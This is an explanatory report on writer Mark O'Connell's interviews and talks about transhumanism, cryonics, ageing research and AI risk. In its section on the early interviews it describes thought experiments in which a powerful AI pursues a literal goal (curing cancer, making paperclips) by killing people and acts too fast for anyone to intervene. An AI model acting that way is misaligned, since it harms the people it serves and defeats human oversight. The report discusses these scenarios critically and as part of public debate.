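# Mark O'Connell's interviews and talks on transhumanism, mortality and AI risk

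## The writer, the book and the record of his public appearances

Mark O'Connell is an Irish writer and literary critic who lives in Dublin. His first book, *To Be a Machine* (2017), is about transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. The book won a £30,000 British award for writing on health and medicine, as The Irish Times' *Mark O'Connell wins £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize for 'To Be a Machine'* reported in 2018. It also led to years of interviews, podcasts and festival events. Interviewers asked what he thought of the people who hope to defeat death and the researchers who fear that artificial intelligence will end humanity. He has since published *Notes from an Apocalypse*, which The Paris Review covered in *How to Survive the End of the World* (2020), and *A Thread of Violence*. He also writes a column for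 The Irish Times.

His answers about AI have changed. When his first book was new, he told Vice that AI exceeding human capabilities was "on the horizon". By December 2025 he was calling superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, hardly more plausible than the second coming. How much weight to give either remark depends on his training, whom he had talked to, and how his words were recorded.

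### A literary critic among engineers

O'Connell has a doctorate in English literature. He told Gerry Gaffney (2017) in *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk*, an episode of the User Experience Podcast, that he has "no real grounding in science at all". His master's thesis compared the Irish comic novelist Flann O'Brien with Jorge Luis Borges. He taught in a university English department, then reviewed fiction and became a books columnist for Slate. He first wrote about transhumanism in a short piece for Mongrel, a small Dublin magazine, and later thought the piece frivolous. He remained interested in the subject and began working on it seriously around the time his first son was born.

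O'Connell suspected for a while that he was the wrong person to write the book. In The Millions' *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), he described being "tormented" by the thought that he had no grounds for judging whether the transhumanists' claims were lunacy. He had a gut reaction to their arguments but could not analyse them. He reassured himself that his ignorance might be, in programmers' terms, a feature of the book rather than a bug. He repeated the phrase to Caspar Henderson in the Five Books interview *The best books on Transhumanism*, and said with some relief that readers had found the humanistic angle interesting and had not questioned his right to write about the subject. He makes the argument most fully in Literary Hub's *Meet Baillie Gifford Prize Finalist Mark O'Connell*, where he says that being a complete outsider gave him a valuable perspective, and that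 the friction between his literary background and a "hyper-rationalist milieu" gave the book energy.

That defence seems right about half of the subject. A critic is well placed to notice a sales pitch, a borrowed metaphor or a religious story in secular dress, and much of what O'Connell says about transhumanists is of this kind. Literary training doesn't help a writer judge whether a frozen brain can be revived or how fast AI will improve. In The Ringer's *Mark O'Connell's Journey Among the Immortalists*, he admitted that he probably should have taken a crash course in coding or formal logic before starting. He told Gaffney that he avoided predictions in the book "largely because I just don't know", though he added that people who do predict the future tend to lack expertise too. His account of what transhumanists want, and why, therefore deserves more trust than his forecasts about machines.

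### *To Be a Machine*

The book is a first-person travelogue. O'Connell visited meetings, laboratories and conferences, mostly in the United States, and recorded what people told him and his own bafflement. At the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, in a business park near Phoenix, Arizona, the chief executive Max More showed him the steel containers that hold the company's frozen clients. The Irish Times' *Who wants to live forever*, a profile from March 2017, gives the prices as $80,000 for a head and $200,000 for a whole body. O'Connell interviewed Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who has claimed that the first person to reach the age of 1,000 is already alive. He rode in a coffin-shaped bus with Zoltan Istvan, who was campaigning for the US presidency on a promise to end death. Near Pittsburgh he stayed with a group who implant devices under their own skin. Their leader, Tim Cannon, had carried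 a device the size of a mobile phone in his arm. It sent his temperature to a laptop, which turned up the heating when he got cold. O'Connell wondered why he would not just get up and turn it on. The book leaves one man unnamed, a corporate speaker who told O'Connell that writers would become obsolete and then dropped a pistachio shell down his own shirt. O'Connell included the incident as petty revenge, but thought it unfair to name the man for that alone.

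He also sought out people who worry about AI, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whom Vice's *February's Best Books, Gadgets, and VR Systems* picked out in its review. He could not interview the most powerful figures in the story. Peter Thiel, the investor whose money O'Connell kept finding behind the technologies he looked into, never replied. Ray Kurzweil, the Google engineering director and best-known prophet of a merger between people and machines, declined. O'Connell told The Ringer that Calico, Google's life-extension company, was "a closed shop", though he also thought it the most interesting thing happening in the field. He said he preferred less prominent people anyway and would only have got Calico's media pitch. That may be so, but the lack of access leaves the book strongest on believers and hobbyists and thinner on the laboratories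 with the money. The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality* puts Larry Page's investment in Calico at $750 million. O'Connell heard few complaints from the people he did meet. Istvan reviewed the book favourably on Amazon and wrote that he knew of no other prominent writer outside the movement who had researched it so much.

### The terms

The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology treats transhumanism as an ideology that aims to overcome humans' present physical and mental limits through technology. In the book, O'Connell mostly reserves the word for people who apply it to themselves, go to the meetings and join the associations. But he told Henderson that he kept meeting people in Silicon Valley who barely knew the term and held the same hopes, and he counts Elon Musk as "more or less explicitly a transhumanist" although Musk belongs to no such group. So when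 O'Connell generalises about transhumanists, he may mean a few committed enthusiasts or much of the technology industry.

Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. The two often go together, and O'Connell says most of Alcor's cryonics clients would rather come back as an uploaded mind in a new body than in their old one.

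The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence transforms or absorbs human life, and Kurzweil dates it to 2045. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds human ability across virtually all mental tasks, which is close to the working definition that Andy Fitch put to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Letter from Utopia*. That definition doesn't require the machine to be conscious, but popular accounts often add consciousness, as The Irish Times did in 2017 when it described the singularity as a moment with "self-aware computers". Doubt that a machine can feel anything doesn't settle whether it can outthink people.

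An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. In *Mark O'Connell*, an interview for his publisher, Penguin Random House, O'Connell said that the transhumanists he met worried little about climate change, partly because they did not expect it to kill everyone.

### The interviews and what they can show

The texts below carry most of his published remarks on these subjects.

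| Date | Source | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2017 | The Ringer | Interview, edited and condensed |
| 27 February 2017 | The Millions | Question-and-answer interview, by Skype |
| 2017, day unknown | Vice | Question-and-answer interview |
| March 2017 | The Irish Times | Profile with quotations |
| 17 June 2017 | Gaffney | Full podcast transcript |
| Autumn 2017 | Literary Hub | Questions for a prize shortlist |
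| Undated | Penguin Random House | Publisher's own interview |
| 2018 | The Irish Times | Prize report with a short phone call |
| Late 2017 to early 2020 | Henderson | Question-and-answer interview |
| 16 April 2020 | The Paris Review | Interview on the second book |
| Various dates | The Irish Times | Signed columns |

Gaffney's transcript is the best guide to how O'Connell talks because it includes his second thoughts. When he suggests that extreme rationalism may be a peculiarly male habit of mind, for example, he immediately remarks that he is hedging. The transcript still calls for a little caution, because in his comment on whether the book is polemical, the transcriber supplied the words "don't think" in square brackets, and the sentence's meaning depends on them.

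Editing an interview can make a speaker seem to contradict himself when he hardly did. O'Connell told The Ringer that Thiel was "not a huge figure in my book". In Literary Hub's *Transhumanism More Nightmare Than Dream*, an essay by Gabrielle Bellot that quotes from her own conversation with him, he calls Thiel "obviously quite a major figure". The full remarks almost agree, because in both he goes on to say that Thiel's money turned up nearly everywhere he looked. Without that point, either remark would have slightly misrepresented his opinion.

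Headlines need even more care, because editors usually write them. In the headline at The Millions, O'Connell does not want to be a cyborg. In the interview he says he does not want to be a machine, but when the interviewer asks "Not even a little?", he answers that he may change his mind. Profiles can mix quotation with the journalist's paraphrase, as Patrick Freyne's does in The Irish Times. The publisher's interview was meant to help sell the book, although O'Connell was no gentler about transhumanism there than elsewhere. Prize reports mostly record what judges thought of him. His signed columns are the firmest evidence of his considered opinions, because he chose both the argument and the words, though probably not the headlines.

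O'Connell can misremember in any of these formats. In February 2017 he told The Millions that he had become interested in transhumanism ten or twelve years before. That June he told Gaffney it was seven or eight. The discrepancy is harmless, but it is a reason to prefer what he said at the time over his later recollections of what he thought.

For the recorded talks, this report relies on listings, which give a title and sometimes a description but no transcript. They show that O'Connell spoke and roughly on what subject, but not what he argued. Contemporary Irish Writing's *To Be a Machine* lists videos of him at the bookshop Foyles, at the dotMD conference and in conversation with the writer Robert Wright. It also lists his talk on "The Dissolving Border Between Humans and Machines" for 5x15, a series that gives each of five speakers fifteen minutes. dotMD is a festival for doctors, and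 the University of Galway's *Medical festival to re-inspire doctors will return to Galway in 2022* mentions transhumanism and AI among its topics. His podcast with Cara Santa Maria, *Transhumanism w/ Mark O'Connell*, and the roughly hour-long *Transhumanism, Technology and Apocalypse with Mark O'Connell* (2018) are also known here only from listings. ICE@Dartmouth's *Cyborgs, Futurists, & Transhumanism* describes a dialogue that would be especially useful because it paired O'Connell with a neuroscientist, Ed Boyden. An edited version appeared in *Great Minds Don't Think Alike*, a collection from the Dartmouth institute.

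Some of the dates on the source pages are wrong. The Five Books interview is dated 20 August 2016, but in it O'Connell looks back on the finished book and on a year spent looking for his next subject. He also describes a week on a mountain in Transylvania. He told Literary Hub that he was on a mountain in Transylvania when he learned, in autumn 2017, that he was on the Baillie Gifford shortlist. If that was the same trip, the Five Books interview took place no earlier than autumn 2017, and it came before he had finished the second book. He and Henderson also speak of his "first" child, which suggests a date after spring 2018, when his wife was expecting another. Little Atoms' *Wellcome book Prize 2018*, a page of podcasts with the winner and the shortlisted writers, is dated June 2017, almost a year before there was a winner.

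A third error, in the date given for Trinity Long Room Hub's *Fellow in Focus* (2024), could mislead readers more than the other two. This recorded conversation between O'Connell and the law professor David Kenny is labelled "Recorded December 5, 2025", but the Hub posted it on 12 December 2024, so the year must be a mistake, most likely for 2024. Anyone who trusted the label would place the conversation in the same month as O'Connell's dismissal of superintelligence and might search it for a second statement of that view. The conversation comes from a year earlier, and its description does not mention AI.

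## Death, the body and the Wellcome Prize, 2017 to 2019

O'Connell agrees with transhumanists that death is unacceptable. He told Gaffney that he started from this view, and that wanting to do something about death was perhaps "not so crazy." He told The Millions, "It's bullshit that we have to die. Who designed this?" The feeling grew stronger when his son was born, which made him realize how fragile people are and left him a little obsessed with death. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *To Be a Machine by Mark O'Connell* quotes a passage from the book in which his wife says that if she had known how much she would love the boy, she might not have had him. O'Connell admitted to Henderson that her remark moved him and that he then sneaked out of the room to write it down.

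O'Connell doesn't think the transhumanists' wish to escape death is strange. In his interview with The Ringer, he traced religion and a good deal of art to the same refusal to accept death. His father, then 73, thought the transhumanists might be "onto something", and O'Connell noticed that older people generally found the idea less outlandish than younger people did. This may be because they see the matter more clearly, or only because they have more reason to hope.

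### The machine view

O'Connell disagrees with transhumanists about the remedy. He told Penguin Random House that transhumanism "makes perfect sense logically if you already think of yourself as a machine", since a machine that runs slowly and wears out needs an upgrade or a replacement. Without that premise, he finds the ambition close to insane, and he doubts that anyone could become a transhumanist without it. Tim Cannon, the man with the device in his arm, held the premise in an unusually pure form. He told O'Connell that most people "make the mistake of anthropomorphizing themselves".

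O'Connell suspects that the premise comes partly from the job. Many transhumanists are programmers who spend their days thinking about systems and efficiency, and they come to identify with their computers. In a passage from the book included in Mockingbird's *The New Gnosticism of the Transhumanists*, he also gives the premise a history, following the computer scientist John G. Daugman, who argued that people explain themselves through their most advanced machines. In antiquity, when those were pumps and fountains, people explained the body through humours. In the Renaissance the model was clockwork, and Freud, writing in the age of steam, described an unconscious full of pressures. Now people describe the mind as software running on the brain.

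This history is a good reason to distrust the computer metaphor, but it can't show that the metaphor is wrong, because ours may be better than those of earlier ages. O'Connell partly conceded this when he told The Millions that the computer was "as good as any" metaphor available, since even "the human spirit" is one, and that he couldn't stop measuring himself by his productivity.

His complaint about intelligence is stronger. Transhumanists kept telling him that the goal was to be "optimized for intelligence", by which they tended to mean computing power. On that measure, he said, people are "always going to lose to machines in the end". He reads Elon Musk's hope of merging brains with AI as a response to the fear of losing. The measure leaves out most of what people care about, which counts against it in a way that the unpleasantness of losing does not. For example, O'Connell started thinking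 about death because of a newborn, and nobody values a newborn for its problem-solving.

O'Connell told Penguin Random House that he "never really came up with a satisfying answer" to what being human means. He suspected it had something to do with not being a machine, but admitted to both interviewers that this was not much of an answer. A critic can reject a bad definition without having a better one, but the lack of one matters when he calls the machine view reductive, because he can't say exactly what it leaves out.

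### Leaving the body

The Gnostics, an early religious movement, believed that a lesser, evil god had made the human body and that the spirit had to escape from it. O'Connell hears the same contempt for flesh in transhumanists who talk of "meat brains" and hope to live as uploaded minds. He doesn't call transhumanism a religion. He told Henderson that it has no formal worship or set dogma but is worth considering alongside religion. Many transhumanists dislike even that comparison. Hardly anyone came to a conference on transhumanism and religion that he attended in Piedmont, California, and he heard that the movement regarded the subject as taboo. Those who do admit the resemblance say that technology can deliver what religion only promised.

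That answer is fair as far as it goes, since an old wish can still come true. The comparison fits transhumanists who want to upload their minds, but it hardly fits the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who wants to keep the body in good repair.

O'Connell compared cryonics to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of heaven justifies belief in God. Some of Alcor's clients seriously doubt they will be revived, but they reason that anyone who doesn't sign up is certain to stay dead. By his account, most of those clients hope to be uploaded, but he told The Millions that existing as disembodied data seemed to him "a fate literally worse than death". Anyone who shares his horror of uploading has a reason to decline cryonics even if the technology works.

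He also connects the wish to escape the body with men. At a London Futurists meeting in Bloomsbury, where people were discussing radical change, he realised that the room could have belonged to any time in the past 200 years because it was full of men. He did interview women in the field, including Natasha Vita-More, a leading figure in the movement, and Laura Deming, who ran a life-extension fund. He told Henderson that transcending the body was an overwhelmingly male "delusion". He has less evidence for this claim than for the number of men in the audience. The technology industry is also mostly male, which might explain the audience without any appeal to male psychology, and O'Connell said he wasn't sure which explanation was right. He had also noticed that the people who responded most strongly to his book were men.

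### Two sums about ageing

Research on ageing is a harder case for O'Connell, because it offers more life in the same body. Its best-known slogan is longevity escape velocity, the point at which life expectancy rises by more than a year for each year that passes. He explained it to Vice using a gain of 1.2 years per year. At that rate, a woman with 30 years left to live would use up 10 of them over the next decade but gain 12 from medicine, leaving her with 32. Her remaining years would keep increasing for as long as the gains continued. She wouldn't be immortal, because a bus could still kill her, as transhumanists stressed to O'Connell.

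For comparison, Finkel (2010) wrote in *Life Begins at 140*, a GQ profile of de Grey, that American lifespans rose by about four months a year during the twentieth century. At that rate, the same woman would have roughly 23 years left after ten years.

O'Connell's version refers to the average lifespan, which can mislead because the average also rises when fewer babies die, and that doesn't lengthen the life of a woman of sixty. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) used remaining life expectancy instead. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying in a given year rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10% a year, the two changes would roughly cancel out. A man with a 1% risk this year would face 1.1% next year at present rates, but 0.99% with the cut.

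Nothing like this is happening yet. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, published in January 2026, reports that gains in life expectancy have slowed, particularly in Western Europe, although parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland are still improving. It also notes that people have repeatedly outlived the limits experts set. However, de Grey expects the jump to come from therapies that repair seven kinds of damage in cells and tissues, and he was never relying on the existing trend.

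O'Connell also told Penguin Random House that, for people like de Grey, bringing a cure forward prevents "thirty September 11ths a week". De Grey himself told Finkel that ageing kills more than 100,000 people a day, "the equivalent of thirty World Trade Centers a day". The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and 100,000 divided by 3,000 is about 33, so de Grey's comparison holds and O'Connell's is too low by a factor of about seven. In Transfigurism's *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine that eliminates aging*, de Grey defines ageing broadly enough to include every disease of old age, which gives him about two-thirds of the roughly 150,000 deaths that occur each day.

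O'Connell found this sort of reasoning "really hard to argue with", because he and the people making it were speaking different languages. He could have questioned it in de Grey's own terms, since the sum assumes that more effort now would bring a cure sooner and that everyone would receive it on the day it arrived. Finkel reports that 28 scientists signed a statement in 2005 calling de Grey's programme "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists. Technology Review, however, offered $20,000 to anyone who could show that the plan was unworthy of debate, and nobody won. De Grey himself wrote in 2004 that effective therapies for people were probably at least 25 years away and could take 100. The moral arithmetic is simple, but it depends on doubtful biology, which O'Connell had said he wasn't equipped to judge.

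### The reply from medicine

In *Rejuvenation Technology*, a talk to effective altruists (people who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good), de Grey rejected this framing. "We're just doing medicine," he said. He wanted to prevent the years of illness that come before death, and he described longer life as a side effect of health. He disliked being called a transhumanist and thought the word "a huge albatross". *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay from June 2025, also argues for extending life and draws on laboratory biology, including the discovery that silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan.

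De Grey does compare the body to a machine. His example is a car more than a century old, designed to last perhaps ten years, whose owners, he says, kept repairing it because they had fallen in love with it. He thinks the body is "not very much" more complicated, though few biologists would agree. But he is describing how to repair a body, much as a surgeon can treat the heart as a pump without thinking of the patient as a machine. O'Connell objects to people who measure a human being's worth by computing power.

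O'Connell's claim that transhumanism needs a machine view of the person seems right about uploading, which makes sense only if a copied pattern of information would still be you. The claim fails for a drug that prevents dementia. A commenter on Mockingbird's article, Mark Plus, wrote that people in the twenty-second century would probably call much of today's transhumanism "health care". Another reader replied that medicine had already begun to detach the body from the person. If so, O'Connell's criticism would also apply to much of ordinary hospital medicine, though he has shown no wish to extend it that far.

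### Who would live longer

His objection about inequality doesn't depend on any theory of what a person is. He told Vice that no health service was going to hand out an immortality pill, and that the people who lived forever would be "Peter Thiel and a bunch of mega-rich assholes". He told Henderson there would be a "radical exacerbation" of existing inequalities.

In his talk to effective altruists, de Grey listed "It'll only be for the rich" among several worries that were "very easy" to rebut. He then addressed dictators, boredom and overpopulation, but did not return to the worry about the rich. He had taken it more seriously in 2004, when he warned that restricting the therapies as AIDS drugs were then restricted would invite large-scale violence. He proposed paying for wide access with the money saved on pensions, since people who stayed healthy would not need to retire. This would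 demand a lot of governments, which would have to set funds aside well before the savings appeared.

O'Connell's objection about unequal access is a good one, but it is in tension with his others, because unequal access is unjust only if the treatment is worth having. The objection is a reason to share a cure for ageing, and perhaps to keep Thiel from controlling it, rather than to do without one. It also weakens de Grey's calculation, because a cure that reaches only the rich would save far fewer than 100,000 people a day.

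De Grey told Finkel in 2010 that a world without ageing would have to stop having babies almost entirely. By his later talk, he expected new technology to support a growing population instead. O'Connell left overpopulation out of the book because it interested him less. That seems a missed chance, because he came to the subject through the birth of his son and agreed with Gaffney that the transhumanist future tends to leave out childbirth.

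O'Connell was less interested in the future than in what transhumanism reveals about the present. Borrowing a term from the novelist J. G. Ballard, he told Henderson that transhumanism was an "extreme metaphor" for the fear of death and for where capitalism seemed to be heading. While working on the book, he began to notice the view of people as machines in daily life. Typing at his desk, he saw himself as one machine entering information into another. In a huge supermarket in Texas, he felt the building was funnelling him along channels designed to extract his data and his money. A literary critic has an advantage in this kind of interpretation, and no discovery about ageing could refute it. For the same reason, it doesn't help anyone decide whether to fund the research.

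### The Wellcome and Rooney prizes

*To Be a Machine* won the £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize on 30 April 2018. The judges had read 169 books over nine months, according to Bookish Beck's *The Wellcome Book Prize 2018 Awards Ceremony* (2018), a blogger's account of the evening. Welldoing's *Wellcome Book Prize 2018 Winner* lists the other five shortlisted books: Ayọ̀bámi Adébáyọ̀'s *Stay With Me*, Lindsey Fitzharris's *The Butchering Art*, Kathryn Mannix's *With the End in Mind*, Sigrid Rausing's *Mayhem* and Meredith Wadman's *The Vaccine Race*. Rausing owns Granta, O'Connell's publisher.

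O'Connell had stayed in Dublin because his wife was about to give birth. He told The Irish Times that he was eating a stir-fry when his agent rang and whispered that he had won. He listened on the phone as his editor, Max Porter, read the acceptance speech, which O'Connell had written "in the certainty it wasn't going to be used". Bookish Beck found it "extremely witty", but neither she nor The Irish Times quoted any of it. He planned to spend some of the prize money on his car, which had lost a wing mirror to a vandal that day.

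Edmund de Waal, the artist and writer who chaired the judges, called the book "a passionate, entertaining and cogent examination of those who would choose to live forever" and said it raised timely questions about mortality and what it means to be human. The news coverage had a similar focus. Associated Press' *Cyborg-lit* (2018) described a book about the quest to defeat death and did not mention AI. The Dublin Review of Books' *Slipping the Mortal Coil* discussed mind, body and soul. De Waal referred to "technology and singularity", and a line in The Irish Times described people who believe they must merge with machines or become obsolete, but neither reference included the fear that AI might kill everyone. This emphasis suited a prize for books about health and medicine, but it gave a lopsided idea of the contents, since O'Connell had told Vice the year before that AI was "such a big aspect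 of the book".

Several reports also called the book the first full-length exploration of transhumanism, including those in Welldoing, The Irish Times and The Press and Journal (*Wellcome Book Prize winner tackles transhumanism*). A Royal Society description of the book uses the same phrase. The identical wording suggests that it came from publicity material, and the claim is hard to defend. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which O'Connell recommended to Henderson, is a very long book by a believer in transhumanism, and the journalist Ed Regis wrote about cryonics and mind uploading in *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* in 1990.

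In September 2019 O'Connell won the Rooney Prize for Irish Literature, which rewards emerging Irish writers. Trinity College Dublin's *Author Mark O'Connell awarded Rooney Prize for Irish Literature 2019* (2019) records that he was the first to win it for non-fiction. Michael Cronin, speaking for the jury, praised his interest in "the humanity of his transhumanists".

O'Connell took up that theme in *Transhumanism*, an interview with the university's student newspaper, Trinity News. He said that transhumanism grows out of a "deeply human discomfort with our own humanity", and he found early signs of it in the epic of Gilgamesh, whose hero seeks a way to escape death. Denying death, he added, is part of being human. If so, he can't fault transhumanists for the denial, only for what they propose to do about death. He attributed the belief that engineers can fix death to the "comical arrogance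 and naivety" of people who had grown rich from technology. Yet after two prizes and more than two years of interviews, he also told the paper that he fundamentally had "no idea what to make of transhumanism".

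## Superintelligence, the singularity and jobs in the early interviews

In his 2017 interviews, O'Connell was clearer about why other people feared AI than about whether he feared it himself. When Vice asked how big a concern AI was, he answered with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on AI. In the example, an AI asked to find the best way to cure cancer wipes out every life form whose cells could divide abnormally, because that is the easiest and quickest way to get rid of the disease.

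### A goal with something missing

The person in the example wants to end cancer and keep the patients alive, but mentions only the first because the second seems too obvious to say. The AI looks for a plan that does what the person asked, and killing every patient would count as complete success because no cancer would remain. O'Connell said computers are "incredibly intelligent, but they're also incredibly stupid". The AI in the example has no ill will, and he told Vice that the people who worry about this don't have "Terminator level malice" in mind. Greater ability makes the problem worse, because a weak program with the same faulty goal couldn't carry out the plan.

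*If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?*, an extract from the book that Slate published in February 2017, has a fuller version. When O'Connell visited Russell in his office, Russell almost at once turned his screen round and had him read a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interfere once it has started, people had better be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Without that speed, the cancer example sounds like an ordinary programming mistake that someone would notice and correct after the first few deaths. In the book, the AI finishes the job before anyone sees the error, a detail O'Connell left out when he told the story to Vice.

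Russell also liked to cite King Midas, who wanted to be able to turn things into gold but asked for a touch he couldn't switch off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point with paperclips. His book *Superintelligence* was an unlikely best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), and O'Connell noticed a copy on Nate Soares's desk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole planet into paperclips and paperclip factories. People die because their bodies are useful material, not because their deaths achieve the goal, as in Russell's example. The paperclip case is therefore more general, since an AI could use extra material for almost any goal, however harmless it sounds.

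An AI clever enough to cure cancer would probably know that nobody wanted this, but understanding what people meant doesn't make a machine pursue it. A tax adviser can understand what a law was for and still look for the loophole. It is harder to say whether real systems would have such rigid goals, and O'Connell doesn't press Russell on that in the extract.

O'Connell gave Gaffney a different account of the fear. He said an AI might "for whatever reason decide to wipe us out" and treat people as people have treated other primates. Russell had insisted to him that the problem was not machines forming their own goals, so anyone who heard only the podcast would have learned the version Russell rejected.

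### On the horizon

When Vice asked which of the transhumanists' ideas were realistic in the short term, O'Connell chose AI. He said that "human-ish level" AI was "probably on the horizon" and that AI that exceeds human capabilities was on the horizon too. He did not use "probably" for the second, more ambitious claim, though he may have meant the word to cover both. He gave no date for either. He had reversed this opinion by the end of 2025.

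O'Connell saw unemployment as the nearer danger. He called AI "an extinction-level event" for "the employment economy" and told The Millions that automation would be much bigger than the original Industrial Revolution. He told The Irish Times that jobs were the one thing the book had left him terrified about, and that the losses would come soon. He wondered what work there would be for his son, who was three. He blamed capitalism more than computers, arguing that owners want to control both the machinery and the labour, and that a machine that does the work gives them both while getting rid of as many people as possible. He expected manufacturing to return from China to the United States only once automation made labour cheaper, and he saw nobody in politics trying to prevent any of this.

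Climate change frightened O'Connell more than AI did. He told Vice that AI was "maybe not the big thing that's approaching us", and told Gaffney that when he imagined the future, he couldn't think beyond the effects of a warmer climate. He also told Gaffney that he had "a fairly high degree of skepticism" about both extinction by AI and a blissful merger with it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had just published *Homo Deus*, which predicted that people would merge with machines, and Gaffney asked whether such a future was already settled. O'Connell wouldn't say, but he thought that history lurched between crisis, progress and reversal, and that the future would probably be very much like the past.

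O'Connell told The Millions that he was "not a prognosticator of the future", but two sentences later he said that an automation revolution seemed inevitable. Perhaps he saw job losses as something capitalism was already causing, and declined to predict only the stranger futures. That would also explain how he could fear for jobs while doubting the singularity, since a program can replace a driver or a translator without being cleverer than people at everything.

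His remark about AI beyond human ability is harder to reconcile with his doubts, because Russell's argument starts from such an AI. Someone who expects it, and still doubts that it could kill everyone, needs a further reason, such as that people will find it easy to give the machine the right goal or will always be able to switch it off. O'Connell gave Vice and Gaffney no such reason. His doubts came from the people who told the story and from how much it resembled older stories. Writing about the book, The New Republic had likewise described him as less interested in evaluating technology than in the people who make it.

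### Programmers as saviours

O'Connell distrusted the fear of AI mainly because it flattered the people who had it. He told Gaffney that technology will be responsible whether AI damns us or saves us, which makes programmers "the only people who can save us". He thought that the fear of extinction took Silicon Valley's "almost narcissistic" belief that an app could save the world and extended it to the fate of the whole species.

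He found support for this in Soares's remark that without people like those at his institute, "the default path is surely doom". O'Connell later learned that "default path" can mean the list of directories in which an operating system looks for a program. He took this as a sign that Soares's doom was exactly the apocalypse a programmer would imagine. The reading is clever, but the remark makes sense in ordinary English as a claim about what will happen if nobody changes course.

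The argument may well explain why the idea caught on in Silicon Valley, but it doesn't show that the idea is false, since people can enjoy feeling indispensable and still be right about the danger. Wiener published his warning in 1960, decades before Silicon Valley began selling apps. Bostrom is a philosopher, and Stephen Hawking, who gave a similar warning, was a physicist. Soares doesn't sound much as if he was enjoying a fantasy of control. He had left a lucrative job at Google, thought the odds were bad, and told O'Connell that AI was going to kill him and "all of us". He did add that fewer than ten people in the world worked on safety full time and that four of them were in his building, which makes his office sound fairly heroic, but he wanted the rest of the field to join them.

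O'Connell supplied a good counterargument himself. In *Would You Become a Computer If It Meant You Could Live Forever?*, a Next Big Idea Club conversation with the Slate editor Dan Kois, he said that people's ideas of the apocalypse are "completely tied to our ideology". He called his own, in which capitalism destroys the world through climate change, "a left-wing apocalypse". He was right that it fits his politics, but climate change is still real. A suspiciously good match between a fear and a person's outlook therefore doesn't count against the risk from AI either.

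Part of his complaint still holds. In the book, he describes a creed in which "we would either be destroyed by bad code or saved by good code". That leaves out governments, courts and voters, who might decide that nobody should build such a machine, or at least not yet. Working out how to state a goal exactly is a job for technical people, but whether to run the risk at all is a political decision. Someone can accept everything Russell says and still object to leaving that decision to programmers.

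In his book, O'Connell is both harsher about the fear and less sure of himself than he was with Gaffney, to whom he voiced only suspicion. He writes that the whole idea at times seemed to him a "narcissistic fantasy of heroism and control", but that at other times he became convinced that he was the deluded one and that Soares was "absolutely, terrifyingly right". The book is the better guide to his opinion in 2017 because it shows that he hadn't settled on one. His reason for siding with Soares was literary, though, and is no better as evidence than the charge of narcissism. He calls himself a pessimist by temperament, and the idea that our own inventions would destroy us felt "poetically, mythologically right" to him.

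### The paradise he found hellish

Many of the people O'Connell met believed that AI might well destroy everyone, but that if it didn't, they would live on as powerful uploaded minds. He told The Ringer that this combination of fear and hope was "not completely irrational". The outcome they hoped for seemed "completely hellish" to him, he told Vice, and he was so worried about it that he never got round to worrying about the worst case.

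He used "the singularity" to mean a merger in which people become pure minds without bodies. The physicist Sean Carroll, in Preposterous Universe's *The Coming Transition in How Humanity Lives* (2024), describes the idea held by the writer Vernor Vinge and Kurzweil as a feedback loop in which AI becomes smart enough to design smarter AI, leading to runaway growth. Soares told O'Connell that the singularity was "the point past which you expect you can't see". Neither of the last two definitions requires anyone to leave their body, and runaway growth in machine intelligence could go well or badly for people who still have bodies.

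O'Connell's horror is therefore a reason to refuse uploading, although he admitted to The Irish Times that he couldn't "quite intellectually justify it". A neuroscientist had given him a more useful objection, that a brain is more like a shoal of fish than a collection of data, and that copying one to a machine is therefore not realistic any time soon.

None of this is relevant to whether people can make a powerful AI safe, and a good outcome doesn't have to include uploading. Soares wanted to run his own mind on something other than "meat", but he also expected a superintelligence to take over scientific progress as a whole, and O'Connell had often heard such people promise cures for disease. An interviewee recommending books on AI for Five Books also hoped for immortality by uploading, along with the end of poverty and suffering. Someone could accept the cures without being uploaded. If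 anything, O'Connell's disgust supports Russell's case, because an AI instructed to abolish death might upload everyone, including O'Connell, if nobody had told it that some people would hate that.

But he doubted that declining would be possible. "Whether or not I find this future appealing, it doesn't matter," he told Kois. Both men had sworn in the 1990s never to own a mobile phone. O'Connell said that nobody had signed up to spend their life on the internet, and that hardly anyone could now stay off it. This is a good point about how technologies become compulsory without anyone imposing them, and it applies to AI in an office long before it applies to uploading.

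He also thought that the transhumanists' future had no place for art, which he believed comes from being confused and frustrated by the world. The machine-made music he had heard reminded him of advertising jingles. His instinct was that no computer could make art, but he told The Millions that he didn't necessarily trust that instinct.

### Kurzweil's universe and Musk's lace

O'Connell found the religious character of the singularity plainest in Kurzweil. He told Henderson that Kurzweil's work could only be read as "essentially a work of religious mysticism". In Kurzweil's version, a superintelligence absorbs everyone, and eventually we turn essentially the whole universe into a computer. O'Connell told Gaffney that Kurzweil looks at the stars and sees a huge supply of energy "sitting out there doing nothing". He described a documentary in which Kurzweil talks about grieving for his father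 and, in the next scene, gazes at the sea and thinks about how much computation is in it. A literary critic expects the sea to stand for death, and O'Connell found the scene slightly moving.

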